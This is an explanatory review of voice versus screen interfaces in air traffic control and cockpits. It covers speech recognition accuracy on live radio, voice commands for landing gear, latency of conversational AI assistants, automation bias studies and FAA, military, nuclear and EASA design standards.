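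In TriControl, the controller gives each instruction using eyes, hand and voice. To tell Flight 421 to descend to flight level 330, the controller looks at the flight's label, swipes down on a touch screen and says "three three zero". The controller can do these three things in sequence or at the same time, then taps the screen to confirm. The workstation sends the instruction by data link or reads it over the radio in a synthetic voice.

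The controller selects a label by looking at it and enters the number by speaking. An eye tracker can detect which of a dozen well-separated labels a person is looking at, but gaze is a poor way to pick a number from a long list, and speaking the number is quicker than searching a menu. The controller talks to the machine but says less overall, because the workstation calls the pilot.

Fourteen controllers tried TriControl after about 15 minutes of training. Over the whole trial they took 5.4 seconds per instruction, compared with 4.7 for controllers using radio and mouse, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09). The 15% comes from a best-case comparison that includes only native German speakers, the second half of the session, and instructions that needed no correction. These instructions took 4.2 seconds, compared with 5.0 for single instructions by radio and mouse. The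 radio and mouse times came from a different group of controllers in earlier trials.

Even in the second half, controllers corrected gestures or speech about 0.55 times per instruction. The 15% gain is therefore an estimate of what trained users might achieve with a better recogniser, and Ohneiser also describes it as potential.

### Accuracy on real radio traffic

Simulations have clean audio and few speakers. *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, gives live-traffic figures from HAAWAII, a project that ran from 2020 to 2022. Air traffic services in the UK and Iceland recorded more than 500 hours of radio calls, 40 of which the project transcribed by hand.

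| | Controllers | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | Under 5% | Under 10% |
| Commands recognised | Over 85% | Not given |
| Callsigns recognised | 97% | Not given |

Newer recognisers may do better. These figures are also hard to compare with those from earlier prototypes, because later systems handle more types of command and count more details, such as units and conditions.

Pilots' speech is harder to transcribe because they speak from noisy cockpits over a radio link, with accents from all over the world. HAAWAII's software became about twice as good at recognising words after training on just one hour of transcribed local recordings. Accent also mattered in TriControl, whose recogniser was tuned to German-accented English. Native German speakers made half as many voice corrections as the other controllers and took 1.7 seconds less per instruction.

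Software is also less accurate on words that are rare in its training data, such as invented waypoint names. Emergencies are a particular concern because people may abandon standard phrases when the message matters most. The Vienna trial included no emergencies. Ohneiser observed that controllers spoke more clearly and kept closer to the standard phrases once they saw that the software was helping them. This may improve recognition in routine traffic and make the calls easier for pilots to understand.

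Noise and speech speed affect people and speech recognition software differently. *Exploring the effects of speech speed and environmental noise* compared the software with 32 people who carried out spoken instructions from a control tower. The people did better than the software when the noise was loud and the speech slow, and the software did better when the noise was low and the speech fast. A controller may therefore be a good check on the software when a pilot calls from a noisy cockpit, but a weaker one when a colleague is talking quickly on a clear line.

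A designer can also reduce the number of missed callsigns by accepting more wrong ones. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues describe a Spanish system that highlights an aircraft on the radar display when its pilot or controller says its callsign. The system highlighted an aircraft only when the recognised callsign completely matched one in the flight plans. It never marked the wrong aircraft in the simulation, but its designers expected it to recognise only 50 to 85% of callsigns. The two controllers who tried it said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight in return for fewer missed callsigns. Accepting more errors may be sensible when the highlight is a circle that disappears after five seconds, but less so for a value that stays in an aircraft's label.

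Some uses, such as checking readbacks, need far greater accuracy than label filling. HAAWAII also tested software that compares each readback with the controller's instruction and warns of differences. Suppose ten readbacks in every thousand are wrong and the software detects eight. If it also misrecognises 2.4% of the controller's commands, as at Vienna, it could produce about 24 false warnings, three for every real one. According to Ohneiser, keeping false alarms below 10% requires a command error rate of less than 0.2%. In tests with six Icelandic controllers, the software detected 80% of readback errors with a false alarm rate of 11%, but the controllers had made the errors on purpose.

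### Voice commands in the cockpit

A recognition failure in label filling leaves a gap or a wrong number in a record, but the pilot has still heard the controller. A failed voice command to an aircraft can leave the aircraft in the wrong state. Carvalho (2026), in *Safety in Single-Pilot Operations*, analyses what could go wrong if pilots used voice commands to set the landing gear, flaps and spoilers during the final approach. The commands are meant to relieve a pilot flying alone of some physical work, at a stage of flight when there is little time to recover from a mistake.

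Carvalho uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which maps who controls what in a system and then looks for circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe. One such circumstance is a cockpit too noisy for the recogniser. The pilot may still give the command because the system has not indicated that voice control is unavailable, or because the pilot wrongly believes that it is working. A pilot who knows that it is not working may keep repeating the command, which adds to the workload while the aircraft remains unprepared for landing.

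Each cause needs a different remedy. Carvalho requires the system to alert the crew when noise has made voice control unavailable, pilots to be trained to recognise this and not keep trying, and a written procedure for what to do next. The pilot could move the levers by hand or, in a critical situation, abandon the landing. The analysis also covers unusual speech patterns, several people talking at once, badly timed commands, and commands given above the safe speed for lowering the gear or flaps.

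A human factors specialist and two flight deck engineers reviewed the work, but Carvalho has not tested the concept with pilots, so there are no figures for how often these failures would happen. The analysis still makes a strong case for keeping the levers, because they work in any amount of noise and a pilot can lower the gear by hand while reading back a landing clearance.

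## Conversational assistants and the detection of wrong advice

A pilot who gives a voice command such as "flaps thirty" can check the flap indicator to see whether it worked. An assistant built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also answer questions, such as which flap setting to use for take-off, but a wrong answer can look and sound exactly like a right one. In a simulator experiment described below, two pilots crashed after an assistant gave them wrong advice about flaps.

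### Where the time goes in a conversation

Suppose the tool advises turning Flight 421, and two minutes later the controller asks an assistant, "Which other headings are safe for Flight four two one?" A sufficient answer is "Above one zero seven or below zero seven three." The times below are based on assumed rates of 150 words a minute for speech, 238 for reading and 40 for typing.

| Step | By voice | With keyboard and screen |
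|---|---|---|
| Noticing a need to ask | No help unless the assistant speaks first | No help unless the assistant displays something first |
| Wording the question | 4 s | 15 s, or one click if the screen offers the question |
| Waiting | Includes a pause to detect the end of the question | The Enter key marks the end |
| Taking in a 9-word answer | 3.6 s | 2.3 s |
| Taking in a 100-word answer | 40 s | 25 s, or less by skimming |
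| Checking | The controller has to remember the answer | The answer stays in view |
| Acting | Leaves the hands free but interferes with the radio | Takes a click, which the controller can make while talking |

Wording the question is the only step that voice clearly shortens. Voice lengthens the answer and makes it harder to check. The wait for an answer depends heavily on what the assistant has to do.

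Voice assistants can reply quickly in simple conversation. *VISAGENT* (2026) describes a voice system that replies an average of 1.05 seconds after a person stops talking. It spends 0.8 seconds of that making sure the person has finished. A push-to-talk button could remove most of this pause, because releasing the button marks the end of the question. Three commercial assistants, iFlytek Spark, ERNIE and Doubao, took 2.2 to 2.5 seconds to reply in recorded conversations.

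The wait is longer if the assistant has to look something up. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems on 100 recorded requests from 12 people, for tasks such as booking a flight or changing a bank payment. The systems had to call the right software tools with the right details. The table gives the time from the end of the request to the part of the reply that contained the answer.

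| System | Tasks done correctly | Time to the answer | Spoke before the person finished | Began with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 6.89 s | 13.5% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 4.25 s | 19.2% | 31.7% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 7.26 s | 14.1% | 8.9% |
| Separate speech and text models in sequence | 45% | 10.12 s | 33.0% | 26.9% |
| Grok | 43% | 6.65 s | 25.5% | 44.3% |
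| Ultravox | 41% | 8.40 s | 47.9% | 88.0% |

The tools in this test returned their results instantly, so a real search for conflicting traffic would add to these times. The fastest system, Gemini Live 3.1, did not reply to 22 of the 100 requests. Filler, such as "Let me check on that", makes the wait feel shorter. Ultravox started talking after about 4 seconds but took more than 8 to give the answer. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a single latency score hides such differences. In a control room, filler would also take up time when a pilot might need to call in.

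People often correct themselves in the middle of a request, and the systems handled this badly. GPT-Realtime did best but completed only 59% of the requests that contained a correction. A controller who said "Flight two seven, correction, four two one" might get safe headings for the wrong aircraft. The exact rates will not carry over to air traffic control, because the errands tested were very different and the models date from early 2026.

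### The cost of a long answer

With GPT-Realtime's 6.9-second wait, the spoken exchange about Flight 421 would take about 14 seconds with the 9-word answer and 51 seconds with a 100-word answer. In the earlier example of a busy sector, the silent gaps between radio exchanges averaged 10 seconds. If the controller starts asking during a gap, a radio call has about a 77% chance of interrupting the conversation with the short answer and a 99% chance with the long one. In the quiet sector, where gaps average 110 seconds, the chances are 12% and 37%.

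A long answer can also go out of date before it ends. Two minutes after the first advice, a heading of 108 keeps Flight 421 clear of Flight 27, but forty seconds later the heading would need to be at least 112.

Speech may contribute to this problem, because people use more words when they talk. In 957 debates between university students and an AI, spoken exchanges were wordier and more repetitive than typed ones. Repetition helps listeners follow an argument, but it delays a controller who needs a single number.

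### Twenty-three pilots at a mountain airport

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants could keep pilots from repeating real accidents. Twenty-three pilots, most of them private pilots, each flew a single-engine Beech G36 alone in Microsoft Flight Simulator. They took off from Telluride, a high airport in the Colorado mountains, with the aircraft at its maximum weight. The temperature was 39°C, which made the air as thin as it normally is at about 14,000 feet.

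Eleven pilots had a question-answering assistant based on Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024. The assistant could search aircraft manuals, flying videos and airport information, and pilots could type or speak their questions. The others had LISA, which monitored the flight and gave short alerts without waiting for a question. LISA used rules and machine learning to compare the state of the aircraft with reports of past accidents and near-accidents. The pilots knew they would evaluate one of two systems, but not which one the researchers had designed to prevent accidents.

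In the first scenario, the engine was not producing full power. The only sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the only safe choice was to abandon the take-off. In the second, the engine worked normally, but the wind favoured a runway that sloped uphill towards a canyon. The pilots had to take off in the other direction with the flaps up, although most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly down. They then had to climb to 14,500 feet without losing too much speed. The pilots had one attempt at the first scenario and up to two at the second.

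| Outcome | Question-answering assistant | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the take-off with the faulty engine | 0% | 80% |
| Cleared the mountains in the second scenario | 36% | 100% |
| Crashed in the second scenario | 64% | 0% |

All 11 pilots with the question-answering assistant took off with the faulty engine and crashed. The assistant could have explained what a reading of 2,500 meant, but only to a pilot who had noticed the reading and asked about it. LISA received the engine speed directly from the simulator. The researchers gave the other assistant a description of the aircraft and the planned route, but don't mention giving it any live data. LISA's advantage may therefore come from its access to the instruments as well as from speaking without being asked.

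By the second scenario, nine of the 11 pilots had stopped using the question-answering assistant. Many found it frustratingly long-winded. The two who still used it both got wrong advice about the flaps, which contributed to their crashes. The assistant had apparently applied the usual rule for training aircraft to one that needed the opposite. The correct setting was in a 419-page handbook, which is hard to consult on a runway. Arnold and colleagues point out that the assistant's answer confirmed what most pilots already believed, so it removed a doubt that might have saved them.

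Seven of the 11 pilots crashed in the second scenario, so at least five crashed without consulting the assistant. The scenario therefore mostly compares LISA to having no help. It is weak evidence of how much harm a chatbot does, but better evidence that pilots will abandon an assistant that takes too much effort to use.

The study does not show whether voice or text is better, because both assistants wrote their output on the screen in the same layout and spoke it aloud. They differed in timing, length, accuracy and access to data. LISA also had an advantage because the test scenario was the kind of accident it was designed to prevent. On ordinary flights, an assistant that always gives unprompted alerts might irritate pilots with false alarms.

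Claude 3 Opus is also an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes about aviation. In a 2026 benchmark of aviation knowledge, the best model answered 82.7% of questions correctly, up from about 75% for the best model in early 2025. Aviation professionals scored around 95% in a small, informal quiz. A better model might have given correct advice about the flaps, but a pilot would still have had to ask it about the engine.

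### Assistants in a Learjet and an airliner simulator

Two other trials tested assistants with professional pilots. Beach's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* describes one in which 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a real Learjet 25. When a pilot had a problem such as a warning light, an assistant on an iPad searched checklists and manuals and returned guidance within seconds. Pilots flew two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without it, and the researchers measured its effect on workload, decisions and fault diagnosis.

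The Stanford team was still analysing the results when Beach's article appeared, and does not seem to have published them since. The team has built a newer version that talks to pilots, which suggests that the Learjet version showed its guidance only on screen.

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Stanford group's earlier text assistant for a simulated Airbus A320. It gave advice automatically after a cockpit warning and also answered typed questions. All three professional pilots who tried it wanted to talk to it instead of typing. Their preference is a strong reason to let pilots ask questions by voice, because typing while flying takes both eyes and hands, but a weaker reason to have the assistant speak its answers. One pilot particularly valued a summary of where the aircraft could divert and why, and a list of airports with runway lengths and weather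 is easier to compare on a screen.

The European trial tested AIR-DA, an assistant that Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed. DLR (2025) put 21 commercial pilots in an airliner cockpit simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. AIR-DA followed the radio exchanges and helped pilots carry out the controller's instructions during taxiing and take-off, then supported decisions in cruise and preparations for landing. Each pilot flew three situations with the assistant and three without.

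DLR tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their decisions, workload, situation awareness and trust in the system. Among other things, it wanted to learn how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the team was still evaluating the data after the trial, and no results seem to have followed. Neither account states whether AIR-DA speaks. Both trials compared an assistant with no assistant, so even full results would be of little use for comparing voice with screens unless the assistants used them differently.

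### Automation bias on a screen

Trust is useful only if people withhold it from bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it adequately, and it is strong with written advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These drops overstate the harm of wrong advice because they also include the benefit of right advice. Even so, wrong advice made even the most experienced radiologists less accurate.

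*Automated decision aids* (2022) found a similar result in a task closer to Flight 421, in which people looked for conflicts between aircraft, both with and without an automated aid. Compared with unaided performance, they were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. Rejecting wrong advice also took them longer than reaching the same answer unaided. A controller therefore needs spare time to catch a mistake, and a slow spoken message uses up some of that time.

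Adding information to the screen doesn't necessarily help people detect wrong advice. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people agreed with an automated aid in 71% of the cases where it was wrong. An explanation raised their trust in the aid but didn't change that percentage. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong. People overrode 39% of the wrong advice but also 28% of the right advice, and more detailed interfaces didn't help them tell the two apart. These results give some reason to be cautious about the heat-map explanations that made air traffic staff more willing to use a conflict tool. In the AdaptiveCoPilot helicopter experiment, pilots made more errors with guidance than without it.

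### Catching errors by ear and by eye

No experiment seems to have given controllers or pilots the same wrong AI advice by voice and by screen. The closest evidence comes from people judging answers to general questions.

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested more than 500 online workers. Each worker had to accept or reject an AI's answers to 40 factual questions. Half the answers were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Some heard the answers and others read them. Answers could come with the AI's confidence as a percentage, and with a sentence or paragraph of evidence from Wikipedia.

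| What came with the answer | Correct decisions, heard | Correct decisions, read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | Not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1% | Not tested |
| Confidence and one sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |

Listeners did as well as readers when the evidence was one sentence long, but significantly worse when it was a paragraph. The sentence took about 15 seconds to hear and the paragraph 30 to 40. Nearly two-thirds of those who heard the paragraphs thought they were too long, while more than 85% of those who read them thought the length was right.

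Workers also accepted similar shares of wrong answers whether they heard short evidence (34%) or read it (32%). The share was 30% when they read a paragraph. In every condition, they mostly accepted wrong answers to the same questions. In one case, the AI named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, and its evidence described his birth and religious order but didn't mention adoption. Such plausible but irrelevant evidence accounted for 60 to 65% of the errors. "To pass behind Flight two seven" could mislead a controller in the same way, because it sounds like a reason for the turn but doesn't mention a third aircraft.

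These results suggest that a controller could judge one short spoken instruction about as well as a written one, and that spoken reasons should be brief. However, the workers knew they would lose money for accepting wrong answers, and half the answers they received were wrong. Controllers whose tool is nearly always right have less reason to stay suspicious. The workers also had nothing else to watch or listen to.

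Two studies of how much people believe an AI are less favourable to speech. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Everyone rated the credibility of short texts, half of which contained factual errors or contradictions. One group heard the texts from a voice assistant, another watched a chatbot type them out, and a third read them on an encyclopedia page.

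In both experiments, people who listened were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones than people who read the encyclopedia page. The difference was small but statistically significant. In the first experiment, people did better with the chatbot than with the voice. In the second, there was no significant difference between the two, and people did worse with the chatbot than with the encyclopedia page. A conversational style may therefore make people less critical even when they are reading.

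In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz ran two experiments with about 400 people each. One group heard answers from a smart speaker and the other read the same words as a search result. Some answers were dangerously wrong, such as advice to feed a wolf. People found the spoken answers more credible overall, and errors reduced the credibility of speech less than that of text, especially among people who cared little about the topic. Controllers care a great deal about a conflict, so the difference might be smaller in a control room.

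All these people rated credibility without having to act on what they heard. A controller may follow advice they slightly distrust, or check advice they find credible.

### Why a voice might be more convincing

One explanation, from Utz, is that listeners can't reread the words to find inconsistencies. In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, people found speech harder to follow but reported about the same mental effort. If memory is the main problem, a replay button or an on-screen copy of the advice should reduce it.

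The other explanation is social. People usually assume in conversation that a speaker is telling the truth, and Utz thinks they extend this assumption to machines that talk. Anderl and colleagues found that the voice and the chatbot both felt more like an intelligent being than the encyclopedia page did. People who felt this more strongly tended to find the information more credible, and a replay button would not remove that feeling.

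*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested the social explanation with a setup similar to a redundant display. All 2,165 participants read the same answers from a simulated assistant, and some also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Adding the voice made the assistant seem more human and made its answers seem more accurate, even though participants could reread the text. It had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, or on whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. The effect varied with the topic, and the experiment did not test whether people noticed errors.

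Other findings are mixed. In another experiment, hearing an application's voice instead of reading its text affected neither how human it seemed nor how much people trusted it. ScienceBlog's *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* summarises research in which people making everyday choices, such as what to buy, were more likely to follow recommendations they heard than ones they read. *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation* (Shi and Xue, 2026) describes a small pilot study in which people who worked with an AI by voice gave it more fragmented instructions and produced worse results. Their trust also tended to match the quality of the work less well, but this difference was not conclusive.

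Gaiser and Utz cite earlier work in which a more humanlike voice made a recommendation system more credible. If that holds for controllers, a plain and obviously synthetic voice would be safer, provided it is easy to understand. A designer could also make the voice change with the AI's certainty. About half of the people in González and colleagues' experiment who heard only the answer wanted this, but nobody in the experiment heard such a voice, so it is unknown whether it would help people reject wrong answers.

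### Text that nobody reads

The case against speech depends on people reading what is on the screen. They may skim it or miss it completely, as the air taxi pilots did with about a third of their silent messages. Plant operators with an AI adviser on the screen often looked at its suggestions instead of the procedures they could have used to check them. Text lets operators check advice, but under pressure they can read "right 20°" and comply without looking at anything else.

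The harm from missed messages depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose it gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 20 are wrong, and controllers catch 14 of the wrong ones on a screen but only 12 by ear. They then let through two more mistakes with speech. If they overlook 1% of silent on-screen messages, however, they miss ten pieces of advice, nearly all of them correct. With a tool this accurate, the missed messages could easily matter more than the two extra mistakes, unless controllers would have found the conflicts in those messages by themselves.

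A tone or a short spoken cue would solve most of this problem. Speaking the full instruction as well might make it more convincing but no easier to check.

The timing of AI advice may protect people from wrong advice better than the choice of screen or voice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged whether two faces matched and, in one condition, saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their own answer. They followed the advice less often than people who had it from the start. When the AI was wrong and they had already judged correctly, they kept their answer 84% of the time. But they also rejected the advice 41% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted them, and overall performance did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

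A conflict tool could work this way by letting the controller choose a turn for Flight 421 and speaking only if that turn would bring the aircraft too close to another. This would require the software to hear the instruction correctly. The controller could then compare the advice with their own independent judgement. But a controller who had not noticed the conflict would not choose a turn, so the tool would still have to speak well before the two and a half minutes ran out.

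## What design standards and regulators say about speech and displays

In a 1972 US handbook on equipment design, B. H. Deatherage offered a rule of thumb: use sound for short, simple messages that call for immediate action, and visual displays for messages that are long, concern places or will be needed again. Current US standards give much the same advice, though it suits warnings better than recommendations that an operator has to check.

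### The 1972 rule and the reasons for it

| Use hearing if | Use sight if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The message is simple | The message is complex | Readers can compare the parts in any order |
| The message is short | The message is long | Listeners have to remember what they have heard |
| Nobody will need it later | Someone will need it later | Text stays and sound does not |
| It concerns events in time | It concerns places | A map shows positions directly |
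| It calls for immediate action | It can wait | Sound reaches people wherever they are looking |
| The eyes are overloaded | The ears are overloaded | Tasks interfere less if they use different senses |
| The place is too bright, or eyes must stay adapted to the dark | The place is too noisy | Glare hides text and noise hides sound |
| The person moves around | The person stays in one place | People away from a screen can't see it |

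The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) includes a similar table for equipment worn by infantry. The experiments described earlier support the advice on message length and later use fairly well. They are less clear on whether sound is better when the eyes are overloaded, since a tone lost most of its advantage over a flash when pilots had more to look at.

The rule doesn't rank its criteria, so designers can't rely on it when those criteria conflict. For example, a controller in a busy sector may have too much to look at and too much to listen to at once. The rule also doesn't distinguish tones from speech, although they have little in common. Doll, Folds and Leiker (1984) reviewed the sounds in five types of US Air Force aircraft and concluded that designers still needed guidelines on what information to present as sound and when to use speech.

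### One text in several standards

The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) covers equipment that the agency buys, including controllers' workstations. It recommends sound when information is "short, simple, transitory, and requires immediate or time-based response". It also recommends sound when the user's eyes are overloaded, when the user is inattentive, or when custom has led people to expect it.

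The FAA took this clause from the 2012 edition of MIL-STD-1472, the US military's standard for human engineering. The same words appear in the 2003 edition of the FAA's standard, in the chapter *Alarms, audio, and voice*, which credits the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (1999). The civil and military standards agree because the FAA copied the military one, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rule is right.

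Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use NUREG-0700 to review the control rooms of nuclear power stations. Its fourth revision, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), makes minor changes to the sections on displays, user interaction and communication. It also adds a section on how a crew's displays and controls work together, including large displays that everyone can see. The crew can all check advice on a shared display, unlike advice spoken into one operator's headset.

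The FAA standard also includes clauses from older editions of NUREG-0700. One recommends that an alarm system alert people, convey the priority and nature of the problem, guide their first response, and confirm whether the response worked. A tone can do the first of these and part of the second. Another clause, which the FAA credits to both the nuclear and military documents, requires critical spoken signals to be at least 20 decibels above the level at which noise interferes with speech.

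The FAA standard recommends sound for simple information, but it also recommends voice for "complex directions or instructions", a line from a 1989 military handbook. These recommendations seem contradictory, probably because the first compares sound with a display and the second compares speech with tones. Speech is the best kind of sound for a complicated message, but a screen may still be better. Designers could cite the standard to support either having the tool speak its reasons for turning Flight 421 or showing them on the screen.

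### What has to back up a voice

The FAA standard's firmest requirement for a visual backup is that every nonverbal audio signal must come with a visual signal that defines the condition. The requirement probably leaves out speech because speech can define the condition itself, but speech is gone once it has been spoken. The standard recommends a visual copy of all essential spoken information only in its guidance on users with hearing disabilities.

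Other clauses deal with the weaknesses of spoken warnings. The system must repeat a critical warning, with pauses of no more than three seconds, until someone corrects the problem or overrides the warning. It should also require the user to acknowledge the warning. The spoken alert in the control room at Überlingen had neither safeguard. The voice must sound formal and impersonal, and it should be distinct enough from radio speech that nobody confuses the two. If a warning could mask another essential sound in a headset, the FAA recommends sending the two sounds to different ears.

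Section 25.1322 of the US federal aviation regulations requires warnings and cautions in airliner cockpits to attract attention through at least two senses, such as hearing and sight. It does not require the full message to be given through more than one sense.

For speech input, the FAA standard requires an easy way to cancel a misrecognised entry, and another input device in case recognition keeps failing. The FAA's *Controls for Flightdeck Systems*, a 2026 draft circular, says that cockpits should have manual controls that override spoken commands, and that pilots should be able to tell quickly whether the system has understood them. Past helicopter projects allowed voice control only for functions that were not required or had little effect on safety.

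The draft also warns manufacturers against relying on word accuracy, because a system might recognise 93% of words but carry out only 65% of commands. Those figures fit a six-word command in which every word has to be right and errors are independent, since 0.93⁶ is about 0.65. Another hazard is that a pilot could confuse the button that starts a spoken command with the one that transmits on the radio.

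### European guidance on AI that talks

The US documents treat speech mainly as a warning or a command. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also addresses conversation with an AI system. It published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

The concept paper separates natural spoken language from procedural language, which uses a fixed set of phrases. A system that uses natural language should acknowledge what the user wants, and detect and resolve misunderstandings on either side. It should also not interfere with the user's other communications and activities. For procedural language, EASA asks for phrases that users can easily learn.

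A readback catches only some mistakes. If the controller repeats "right twenty degrees" correctly but turns Flight 27 instead of Flight 421, the tool would have to detect the mistake from the radio call or the aircraft's movement. It is also difficult to keep the tool's speech from interfering with radio calls in a sector where they fill half the time, even if the tool waits for a gap.

The concept paper calls for systems that can combine or change channels to suit the task, the conditions and the user's state. This gives designers more freedom than the FAA standard, which warns against adaptive automation that acts unexpectedly or when the user may not want help. The AdaptiveCoPilot experiment provides some support for the FAA's caution, since choosing the channel from brain signals did not measurably reduce errors compared with choosing it at random.

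EASA has since begun turning its guidance into a regulatory framework. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, reported a three-month consultation. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal applies to AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (Level 2). The tool advising on Flight 421 would be Level 1, because the controller makes the decision and gives the instruction. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add this framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

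The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives the title of the first proposal, which refers to "acceptable means of compliance". These are methods EASA accepts for meeting a requirement, but a company can propose a different one. Much of the text would therefore not be mandatory the way a regulation is, even after adoption.

### Which documents are binding

| Document | Version | Legal status |
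|---|---|---|
| US aviation regulations, such as section 25.1322 | Current regulations | Binding for the aircraft they cover |
| FAA design standard | December 2016 | Binding on a supplier if the contract applies it |
| MIL-STD-1472 | Revision H, September 2020 | Binding on a supplier if the contract applies it |
| NUREG-0700 | Revision 4, January 2026 | Guidance for reviewers |
| FAA circular on cockpit controls | 2011, with a 2026 draft | Voluntary guidance |
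| EASA concept paper | Issue 02, March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal |

In the FAA standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The standard requires a visual backup for tones but only recommends when to use sound, so even a contract that applies the whole standard leaves the designer some choice about when to use sound.

The cockpit circular has been due for replacement since this summer. According to AIN (2026), the FAA accepted comments on the draft until 24 September. The FAA lists the earlier version, *Controls for Flight Deck Systems* (2011), as active. Neither version can create a new legal duty, so a manufacturer can ignore the advice on voice commands but must still meet the regulations behind it, including one against cockpits that demand unreasonable concentration from pilots.

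### Flight 421 with four minutes left

Suppose the tool gives its advice when Flight 421 and Flight 27 are about 50 miles apart and four minutes from coming within 5 nautical miles of each other. A 20-degree right turn keeps them at least 8.7 miles apart if it starts at once, and still preserves the 5-mile minimum if it starts within 1.9 minutes.

| Line of the 1972 rule | Four minutes left | Twenty seconds left |
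|---|---|---|
| Simple and short? | The instruction is, but the reasons are not | Only without the reasons |
| Needed later? | Yes, for checking and for the radio call | Only for the radio call |
| Time or place? | Both | Both |
| Immediate action? | No | Yes |
| Eyes or ears overloaded? | Depends on the traffic and the radio | Possibly both |

With four minutes left, the rule favours the screen, because the controller has to check a spatial solution against other traffic and nothing requires an answer within seconds. The FAA standard's guidance on decision aids fits this case well. It recommends a short explanation with more detail on request, an indication of how certain the advice is, and access to the data behind it. It also recommends queuing incoming messages so that they don't disrupt the current task.

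To limit automation bias, the FAA recommends that information from the automation be no more prominent than the other information people need to check it, which counts against speaking the advice. A voice saying "right twenty degrees" is much more prominent than the label of a third aircraft that the turn might endanger. A tone or a short cue naming Flight 421 would draw attention to the problem without making one solution stand out as much.

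### Flight 421 with twenty seconds left

The rule favours speech when 20 seconds are left. When reaction time is critical, the FAA standard requires a two-part signal to start with half a second of alerting sound and then give all the essential information within two seconds. At 150 words a minute, that allows five words, which is enough for "four two one, right twenty" but not for the original 14-word sentence.

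The advice itself would now be wrong. The aircraft are 8.8 nautical miles apart, and keeping the 5-mile minimum would take an instant turn of about 70 degrees. At this speed, an airliner banked at 25 degrees turns about one degree a second, so it would turn about 20 degrees in the time left. A turn could still make the aircraft pass farther apart, but not far enough to keep the minimum.

The aircraft are also only about 47 seconds from meeting. If the timing matched Überlingen, TCAS would order one crew to climb and the other to descend about ten seconds after the tool spoke. By the time the controller had heard the advice and radioed one of the crews, that crew might already be responding to TCAS.

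The FAA advises against decision aids when there is too little time to act on a decision. On that advice, the tool should stop recommending a turn at this point and only warn of the conflict. The warning would have to be easy to silence, so that it doesn't talk over the controller's call to the pilot.

### Urgent advice that needs an explanation

The rule is fairly easy to apply at either deadline, because the controller has time to read the reasons in one case and no time for them in the other. The difficult case is in between. If the tool detects the conflict two and a half minutes ahead, the controller has only about 24 seconds to start the 20-degree turn. Speech is better for prompting quick action, but the screen is better for showing the geometry and any third aircraft. Deatherage's rule doesn't determine which to use, and neither do the FAA's clauses on sound and decision aids. The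 FAA recommends giving a short explanation first but does not specify whether to speak it.

The tool would satisfy most of the clauses if it spoke the callsign and the turn, and drew the conflict and the alternatives on the radar display. Research on driving offers some support for using both channels. A U.S. Department of Transportation guideline cites a simulator study in which people drove and navigated better with sound and visuals together than with either alone. They also responded better to emergencies with the combination or sound alone than with visuals alone.

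However, drivers seldom have to decide whether the directions they follow are safe. A controller who hears "four two one, right twenty" with 24 seconds left may radio the turn before looking at the drawing. Speaking a reason such as "left conflicts with Flight eight eight" would take about three more seconds, and the controller would still have to find Flight 88 on the screen to check it.
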